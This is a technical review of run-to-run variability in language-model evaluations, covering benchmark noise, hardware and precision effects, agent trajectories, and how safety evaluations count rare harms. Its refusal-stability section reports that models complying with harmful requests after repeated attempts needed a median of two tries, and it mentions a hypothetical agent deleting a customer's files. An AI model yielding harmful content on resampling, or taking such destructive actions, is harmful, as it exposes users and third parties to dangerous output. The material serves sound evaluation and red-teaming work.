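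### Sampling noise that looks like instability

A label based on a few runs can change even if the model and its numerics stay the same. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied labels that mark a prompt as hard if a model solves it in at most 10% of attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 mathematics problems with five training seeds, which control randomness in training but not in decoding. They used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the sets of hard prompts.

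With 32 attempts per prompt, the sets from different training seeds had an average overlap of 0.751, a disagreement of 0.249. When Chakma and colleagues evaluated one unchanged checkpoint twice, the overlap was only 0.798, a disagreement of 0.202. Resampling alone thus reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between training seeds. With 128 attempts, it reproduced about 74%, although that comparison used only one pair of training seeds.

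The 81% is a ratio of two disagreement rates, not a share of variance, so it doesn't mean that training caused the remaining 19%. Still, most of the disagreement could have appeared without any difference in training.

This is because prompts near the cut-off often get different labels in different evaluations. If the true chance of success is exactly 10%, the model has a 60% probability of solving the prompt at most three times in 32 attempts, so two evaluations will disagree on its label 48% of the time. Chakma and colleagues used this binomial model to predict the overlap for any number of attempts. The predicted overlap was 0.63 for 8 attempts and 0.73 for 16, and they projected that an overlap of 0.90 would need 242. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. The measured overlaps were about 0.03 higher than predicted, but both were inside the predicted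 intervals.

Splitting the attempts into smaller batches makes the labels less stable. One evaluation with 128 attempts had a repeat overlap of 0.877. Dividing the 128 attempts into four blocks of 32 and requiring all four to mark a prompt as hard lowered the overlap to 0.791.

### Baselines

The first baseline is an exact replay, which repeats a run with the same settings. If any tokens differ between the two runs, an uncontrolled part of the system is contributing to the measured rate. *The Date You Didn't Set* reports a difference of exactly zero between two greedy runs with the same date and batch layout, and a small amount of BF16 noise when the batch layout changed. Luo and Yu also got zero when they compared two runs that both used the full cache.

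Hosted models often fail this test. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that calls a hosted model. Over eight runs with the same search seed and initial samples, the score changed on 23 of 120 tasks.

Seed-to-seed disagreement, the second baseline, measures how much the output varies without a perturbation. Suppose 12% of answers differ between two configurations that use the same seeds. If 11% differ between two seeds in one configuration, changing the configuration had about the same effect as changing the seed. If only 1% differ between seeds, the change of configuration probably did affect the model's answers.

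To test for a change in the distribution of answers, the evaluator can use independent seeds throughout and compare the disagreement between configurations, $A_{XY}$, with the disagreement within each, $A_{XX}$ and $A_{YY}$. If $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ in the two configurations, then

$$A_{XY} - \frac{A_{XX} + A_{YY}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

The result is zero only if both configurations give every answer with the same probability. But it is insensitive to small changes because the differences in probability are squared. If one configuration is right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and all wrong answers count as the same, the result is only one percentage point. Comparing the two success rates directly would detect the change with far fewer runs.

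Freezing the seed can make the baseline variation misleadingly small. In *The Price of an Explanation*, the number of solved tasks had a standard deviation of 0.19 over four repetitions with the same initial samples, and 2.24 over three independently drawn sets. An error bar from the frozen runs would have been about 12 times too small for a claim about newly drawn samples.

### Intervals that respect the prompts

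Comparisons on the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt with many near-ties will tend to diverge under every seed. Suppose an evaluator compares 20 pairs of runs on each of 100 prompts and finds a divergence rate of 40%. Treating the 2,000 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. For $m$ comparisons per prompt with a correlation of $\rho$, the true variance is larger by a factor of

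$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the factor is 10.5 and the standard error is 3.5 points. The 2,000 comparisons then contain about as much information as 190 independent ones.

A clustered bootstrap accounts for this without a separate estimate of $\rho$. The evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each prompt together, recomputes the rate and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Luo and Yu resample whole documents this way, even though they have 64 pairs of runs for each. The same method works for flip rates, where thousands of token positions may come from only a few dozen prompts.

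Repeating a benchmark on the same questions does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking, because the choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5.

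Comparing two models or configurations question by question removes much of this noise. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that the gap between two typical models must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated. Pairing the questions reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

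### Settings to report

For sampled evaluations, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs and a report of the average accuracy, the average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32. A reader also needs the following details to interpret or reproduce a divergence rate:

- the exact model version and any quantization of its weights or cache
- the full prompts, including the chat template, the system prompt and any date in it
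- the temperature, top-p and top-k settings, the sampling method, the seeds, and whether compared runs share random draws
- the number format, GPU type, number of GPUs, software version and any deterministic mode
- the batch size or server load, and whether the server reuses cached text
- the token limit, the actual output lengths and the treatment of texts that end before they diverge
- the number of prompts, the runs per prompt, and whether the rate compares pairs or larger groups
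- the method for extracting answers and deciding whether two of them match
- the results of both baselines, and the unit that the intervals resample

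## How often divergence changes the answer

A small numerical difference can change a model's text without changing its answer. In the experiments below, the share of diverging texts that end in a different outcome ranges from about 3% to about 70%, depending on the model, the task, and whether two different wrong answers count as a change.

### Benchmark scores on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score moves when only the hardware setup changes. They tested two reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, and two ordinary instruction-following models. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048. Each model answered the same questions with greedy decoding in the 12 configurations mentioned earlier, which combined two or four GPUs, either A100 or L40S, with batches of 8, 16 or 32.

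The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
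| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, BF16 results varied by 1.2 to 2.3 points for the reasoning models and 0.4 to 1.4 for the other two models. FP32 reduced the variation in every case, though not always to near zero. On the medium-difficulty problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B still varied by 0.78 points in FP32, compared with 2.08 in BF16. FP16 usually, but not always, reduced the variation relative to BF16, even though FP16 texts diverge later than BF16 ones.

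A score can also stay the same while the text changes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in FP16 had identical accuracy on AIME'24 in all 12 configurations, even though at least two of the 12 outputs differed on 73% of the problems. The model solves only about 11% of these problems when sampling, so the changed text probably led to another wrong answer in most cases.

Answer lengths varied much more than scores. The next table gives the standard deviation, in tokens, of each problem's answer length across configurations, averaged over problems.

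| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9,190 | 2,774 | 5,990 | 2,090 | 0 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9,349 | 4,015 | 7,822 | 2,518 | 0 | 146 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 211 | 53 | 48 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 119 | 124 | 50 | 41 | 0 | 3 |

A standard deviation of 9,000 tokens is more than a quarter of the reasoning models' token limit. Some runs may finish normally while others on the same problem reach the limit, though the paper does not report this breakdown. Yuan and colleagues warn that the variation in length could undermine research on making reasoning shorter. The average length over 30 problems would vary less, with a standard deviation of about 1,700 tokens if problems vary independently.

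### What a spread of 9.15 points means

The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation" in accuracy. This figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst scores is wider. Across the six A100 configurations, the DeepSeek-Qwen model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 problems in BF16, a range of 17 percentage points. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six.

To judge whether 9.15 points is a lot, it helps to know how much the score would vary if the model made a completely fresh attempt at every problem. A right-or-wrong result has a variance of at most 0.25, so the average over 30 independent problems has a standard deviation of at most

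$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 9.1\%$$

The measured value of 9.15 is about the most that fresh attempts could produce, and reaching it would require the model to have a 50% chance of solving every problem. Some AIME'24 problems are surely easier for the model than others, so 9.15 is probably an overestimate.

Twelve configurations are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a measured spread of 9.15 points would be compatible with a true value from about 6.5 to 15.5. The spread also differed between the two halves of the experiment, at 5.4 points on the A100 GPUs and 11.8 on the L40S GPUs. With only six scores in each half, that difference could be due to chance.

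The spread also depends on the size of the benchmark. One AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, and a benchmark of 500 problems with the same instability per problem would have a spread about four times smaller.

### Numerical differences under random sampling

Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged each model's accuracy over 16 or 64 runs. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of those averages on AIME'24 across the six A100 configurations.

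| Model | BF16, 16 runs | FP16, 16 runs | FP32, 16 runs | BF16, 64 runs | FP16, 64 runs | FP32, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.51 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

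More runs reduced the BF16 spread for all four models. The ranking of the formats by spread is less reliable, since with 64 runs the DeepSeek-Qwen model varied twice as much in FP32 as in BF16. Yuan and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of problems.

These results also allow a rough comparison between greedy and sampled runs. If sampled runs vary independently, the spread of single runs is the spread of their average multiplied by the square root of the number of runs. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model, this gives 3 to 7 points, depending on the format and the number of runs. This may be an underestimate, because runs in different configurations may have shared some random draws. Greedy BF16 runs on the same GPUs had a spread of 5.4 points, so greedy decoding in BF16 may vary about as much between hardware setups as sampling does between seeds, at least for this model on long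 problems.

BF16 did not consistently lower accuracy. Across the six configurations with 64 runs each, the DeepSeek-Qwen model solved an average of 54.9% of AIME'24 problems in BF16, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.4% in FP32. The DeepSeek-Llama model scored 1.2 points lower in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24, but 1.0 point higher on MATH500.

### From changed texts to changed answers

Du and colleagues counted how many individual answers changed between BF16 and FP16, which accuracy does not show. On GSM8K, TinyLlama-1.1B wrote identical text in both formats on 41% of prompts and gave the same final answer on 58%, so only 17 of the 59 diverging pairs agreed on the answer. TinyLlama gets 2% to 4% of these problems right, so most of the matching answers are probably wrong, and most of the differing pairs are probably two wrong answers. Recomputing near-tied logits in FP32 raised the share of prompts with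 the same final answer to 72%.

They found a very different pattern when they ran the code that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote for HumanEval's 164 problems. The two formats produced identical text on only 26.2% of problems, but the programs either both passed or both failed the tests on 97.6%. This measure counts two different faulty programs as agreeing, but the model solved about half the problems, so many outcomes could have changed. TinyLlama's outcomes agreed on every problem, but this is much weaker evidence because the model solved only one.

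The table lists these results alongside Xin and colleagues' batch-size tests, described earlier. The last column shows the ratio of changed outcomes to changed texts.

| Model and task | What varied | Texts that differed | Outcomes that differed | Changed outcomes per changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | Batch size | 60% | 2.5% (final answer) | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | Batch size | 37% | 1.2% (final answer) | 3% |
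| Qwen2.5-3B, HumanEval | Number format | 74% | 2.4% (pass or fail) | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Number format | 75% to 82%, depending on the prompt format | 19% (right or wrong) | About 25% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, GSM8K | Number format | 59% | 42% (final answer) | 71% |

Qwen2.5-3B has both a low ratio and a fairly high one, so the ratio is not a fixed property of a model. This is probably because a diverged output is much like another attempt at the problem. Divergence would then change the result often when the model's answers often vary between attempts, and seldom when nearly every attempt gives the same answer.

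On that account, a model that solves problems more reliably should switch between right and wrong answers less often. Du and colleagues found some support for this with Llama-3.2-3B, prompted in the format it was trained on. It solved 66% of the GSM8K problems in each number format, and only 2% of problems changed between right and wrong. The rate was 19% in the Qwen2.5-3B test, but both the model and the prompt format differed, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the difference.

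### Why changes cancel in an average

Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. The individual results were:

| | Right in FP16 | Wrong in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in BF16** | 18 | 9 |
| **Wrong in BF16** | 10 | 63 |

Nineteen problems changed between right and wrong, nine in one direction and ten in the other, so the scores differed by one point. Both runs solved only 18 of the 37 problems that at least one run solved. Such changes tend to cancel because rounding doesn't particularly favour the token that leads to the right answer.

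McNemar's test uses only the problems whose result differed between the two runs and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A 9 to 10 split is as even as 19 tosses can be, so there is no evidence that either format is better. On HumanEval, all four changes favoured FP16, but four tosses all come out the same one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125, which is also too weak to conclude much. The test can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than six changes, and six are enough only if they all go the same way.

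The test can also point to a possible loss of accuracy. When Du and colleagues applied their FP32 repair to Mistral-7B in BF16, one wrong answer became right and six right answers became wrong. The p-value is again 0.125, and they say they cannot distinguish a small real loss from chance. The same repair corrected eight of Llama-3.2-3B's answers and spoiled nine, so the score barely moved despite the larger number of changes.

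Two configurations can differ in accuracy even when a test finds no significant difference. With 19 changes in 100 problems, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the one-point gap could reflect a real advantage of several points for either format. For this model and task, a user's answer depended on the format about one time in five, a rate the test does not measure.

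### Agents

An agent alternates between writing text and using tools, such as running a search or editing a file. If two runs issue different commands, they get different results, so the model's later inputs differ in those results as well as in the text it wrote.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from GitHub. An agent solves an issue if its change to the code passes automated tests. The study used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters. Each model worked with two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results. Each combination attempted every issue ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the developers' suggested temperature, for a total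 of 60,000 trajectories.

Across the 12 setups, the best and worst of ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. A claimed gain of two or three points based on single runs could therefore easily be noise.

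A temperature of zero did not make the scores steadier. Qwen3-32B's scores on the R2E-Gym scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler nano-agent scaffold, the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both temperatures, but the average score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore measure a worse agent whose scores are no more repeatable.

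Trajectories diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first divergence was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. An agent has normally not received any tool output by then, so the first difference probably comes from the model's sampling or arithmetic.

In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B was asked to make Django's Paginator class, which splits lists into pages, support Python's standard iteration. The first 93 tokens were identical. One run then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a cascade from token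 94, but without resampling from that point, one pair of runs can't establish that the changed token decided the result.

All of these results come from open-weight models. Yuan and colleagues tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues' answer-level tests used models of 1 to 7 billion. Bjarnason and colleagues used larger models, but none of the three studies measured the leading commercial systems of 2026. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, tested a commercial model, GPT-4, on 20 small faulty programs. At temperature zero, the average similarity between its repeated fixes ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 across programs, where 1 means identical text. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and the paper reports the number of runs inconsistently.

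### The chance that every attempt succeeds

An average score does not distinguish an agent that always solves half its tasks from one that solves every task half the time. Two further measures do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If an agent has attempted a task $m$ times and succeeded $c$ times, the estimates are

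$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $m$. The evaluator averages the results over tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 attempts. In 35 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, all three succeeded, so pass^3 is 29%. Only one choice contains no successes, so pass@3 is 99%.

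Of the two agents that average 50%, the one that always solves the same half of its tasks has a pass^5 of 50%. The one that solves each task half the time has a pass^5 of $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

Bjarnason and colleagues' agents fall between these extremes:

| Agent | All five succeed (pass^5) | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, temperature 1 | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
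| Devstral-2 on nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

If every task were equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its pass^5 would be $0.344^5$, or about 0.5%. Its actual pass^5 is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time. Still, fewer than half of its successes are on tasks it would solve in all five attempts.

These figures also give a range for how often two runs disagree. For DeepSWE-preview, five attempts give mixed results on 52.9 − 15.5 = 37.4% of tasks. On each of these tasks, either four or six of the ten pairs of attempts disagree, so two runs disagree on between 15% and 22% of all tasks, even though the standard deviation of the agent's overall score was only 1.5 points. For Devstral-2, two runs disagree on 11% to 16% of tasks.

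The higher-scoring agent in the table is the more consistent one, but the scaffold matters too. Devstral-2 also had the study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5, on R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a different summary, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It equals 1 if repeated runs of a task always give the same result. The disagreement rates above imply a value of about 0.50 to 0.67 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.65 to 0.77 for Devstral-2. Unlike pass^k, it doesn't require choosing $k$, but it doesn't show whether the agent's consistent results are successes or failures.

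Ten runs are too few to show, with either measure, that an agent almost never fails. An agent that solves a task in all ten attempts gets a perfect pass^k for every $k$ up to 10, but its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%.

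## What divergence rates can and cannot show about deployment risk

The answer disagreement rate sets a minimum on how often a model is wrong, but no maximum, and it doesn't measure how much damage a wrong answer does.

### What disagreement proves about error

If two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the two runs' error rates over a set of such questions, and $A$ their answer disagreement rate. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so $A \le e_1 + e_2$, and therefore

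$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{A}{2}$$

In Du and colleagues' test, TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 runs gave different final answers on 42% of GSM8K problems. At least one of two different answers must be wrong, so the runs' average error rate had to be at least 21%. Their actual error rates were 96% to 98%. The bound is loose because two different wrong answers count as one disagreement and two identical wrong answers count as none. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore has a disagreement rate of zero.

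Because each question has only one right answer, the share of runs that answer it correctly cannot exceed the share that give the most common answer. If five runs answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 21, at least two are wrong.

Both limits require a question with one right answer and a scorer that does not treat "12" and "12 dollars" as different answers.

### Rare harm and near-certain harm

Safety tests usually sort outputs into harmful and harmless. Let $q$ be the probability that a sampled response to a prompt is harmful. Two independent runs disagree if exactly one of them is harmful, which has probability

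$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Replacing $q$ with $1-q$ leaves this unchanged, so rare harm and near-certain harm produce the same disagreement rate:

| Chance of a harmful response | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

If an update lowers disagreement from 18% to 2%, the chance of harm may have fallen from 10% to 1% or risen from 90% to 99%. Anyone who reads the outputs can tell which happened, but the disagreement rate alone doesn't show it. Averaging over prompts can hide even more. A model that always refuses half of all harmful requests and always complies with the other half has a disagreement rate of zero.

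### What clean runs rule out

Counting harmful outputs directly is more informative. The chance of seeing at least one in $k$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 1%, an evaluator has a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour in 10 runs, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300.

If $n$ runs produce no harmful output, the usual 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ gives

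$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.3% after 1,000. Even a record of 1,000 clean runs is therefore compatible with 3,000 harmful outputs per million requests.

A small number of observed successes also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If an agent completes a dangerous task in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. The three successes do establish that the agent can complete the task.

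These calculations assume independent runs, and as with divergence rates, extra runs of the same prompts add less information than new prompts. In the extreme case where some prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do, running 20 prompts with 50 seeds each is no better than running each prompt once. If none of the 20 leads to harm, up to 14% of all prompts still could. An evaluator who wants to limit the average risk over many users' requests should therefore add prompts, while one who is worried about a particular prompt should add seeds.

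### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A model that handles millions of requests can produce behaviour that no test of ordinary size would catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from each query's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that a response to query $i$ shows the behaviour. If the model answers each of $n$ queries once, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

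$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Two runs of any one of those queries would disagree on whether it fails only about once in 50,000 tries.

In practice, a few queries are often much riskier than the rest, so Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest ones:

1. Estimate $p$ for several hundred or a thousand test queries.
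2. Convert each value to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line implies that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have a $p$ of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Reducing it by a quarter twice more gives a $p$ of at least 0.56% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

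Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, with automatically written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most of the tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tested, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

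A factor of ten is a large error for most purposes, but a clean test record gives no estimate of how the risk grows. The forecasts' main weakness is that they assume deployment queries resemble test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their deployments were small enough to simulate, so the forecasts remain untested at millions or billions of queries.

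### Refusals that change with the seed

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request once will refuse it again. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model.

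The table shows the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds at one temperature. The last column shows the share of all responses that were refusals.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
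| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Anyone who chose the model with the steadiest labels out of the four would have chosen Gemma, which refused least often. Qwen3-8B refused most often, yet its labels changed more than Gemma's at every temperature. Four models are too few to establish a trend.

The flip rates are also higher than the share of individual responses that deviate, because a request counts as changed if even one of its five labels differs. For Llama at temperature 1, 23.6% of requests changed, but only 7.4% of responses had a label other than the most common one for their request.

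Many changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of requests changed label somewhere in the 20 settings. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. The rate also gives a label change on a request for song lyrics the same weight as one on a request for malware, although instability varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label on 89% of requests involving copyrighted material, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests.

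Some of the flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same response under all five seeds on 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of them. Larsen therefore attributes at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero to the judge. The true number could be much higher, about 51 if the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests. The problem was much smaller for Llama, whose identical responses got mixed labels on only 1 of 643 requests. The judge ran at the default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

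Larsen recommends several samples per request and measures how often a small sample reproduces the majority label of a larger one. For Llama, a single response matched the majority of 20 on 92.5% of requests, and three responses did so on 95.1%. Matching the majority is a poor standard for rare harm. If a model complies with a dangerous request 10% of the time, the majority label is "refuse", and a larger sample only makes that result more likely. Three runs have a 27% chance of including a compliant response, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

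An attacker can repeat a request after a refusal. For the 454 model-request pairs with at least one fully compliant response, Larsen calculated that the median expected number of attempts to get one was two. In half of these pairs, the model complied at least half the time, so these were not rare failures. The median excludes pairs in which compliance was so rare that it never appeared in 20 runs.

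### Stable attitudes to risk

Larsen's models are small by current standards. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured stability in frontier models, but for choices between gambles rather than refusals. A model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here an imaginary currency) and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model has no preference between the two. It is about 10 for a model that maximises its expected winnings and lower for a more cautious model.

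The study separates two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the model answers the same prompt many times at temperature 1. Perturbation stability is the largest difference between certainty equivalents when the experimenters change a detail of the prompt that should not matter. Both are measured in tokens, and lower values mean more stable behaviour.

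| Model | Same prompt repeated | Order of the options | Sure amounts shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by the paper's own definitions, although the text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others.

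Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the other three are steady because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the prompt presents the options. Results from more realistic scenarios partly support this. Models made steady choices, even when they were cautious, if the prompt stated a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing if a number fell too low. Their choices were less steady when the prompt left open whether caution was appropriate. A model can therefore be steady because it applies the same rule every time, whether or not the rule suits the situation.

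Stable behavior on a small gamble did not predict behavior on larger ones. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a dollar gamble from \$10 to \$10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted a sure amount about 5% below the expected value at \$10 and about 15% below it at \$10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap grew from zero to about 8%. Repeating the \$10 gamble with more seeds would not have revealed either change.

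Some variation may be desirable. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was about 1.1 tokens lower when it chose for a person than when it chose for itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was the same in both cases. A user who wants an agent to be careful with other people's money might prefer Opus 5, even though its choices were less stable. All the gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict how an agent acts in situations that matter for safety.

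### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab treats differences between repeated runs as a bug to fix. The case for this is strongest after a failure. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files because of an output that the model produces once in 10,000 runs. With a recorded seed and deterministic kernels, an investigator can reproduce the output on the first try, then change one part of the prompt at a time to find the cause. An investigator using fresh random draws would need 10,000 runs on average to see the output again.

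Repeatable inference also makes regression tests, which check whether a software update has broken anything, easier to interpret. If a deterministic server produces a different token after an update, the update caused it, whereas on an ordinary server a change in batch size could be responsible. Reinforcement learning benefits too, because the model learns from its own outputs, and the training software needs to assign those outputs the same probabilities as the software that generated them.

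Joshi and colleagues take the opposite position, because a single greedy run shows only one of a model's possible responses. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt 10% of the time, its greedy response may still be a refusal. An evaluator who tests only at temperature zero would record the prompt as safe, even though customers of a product that samples its responses would regularly get the harmful one.

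Some of the accompanying evidence is weaker than this argument. One experiment measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept when the questions in four standard language tests were altered. Claude kept 85% to 91% with sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. But the sampled score came from a majority vote of ten answers, so voting may explain some of the gain.

In another experiment, the paper calls an error under greedy decoding a "collapsed failure" if at least one of several sampled attempts is right, and concludes that the model knew how to solve the problem. But one of the three test sets consists of yes-or-no questions. A model guessing at random would get such a question right at least once in 16 attempts more than 99.99% of the time, so a single correct answer isn't evidence that the model knew how to solve it.

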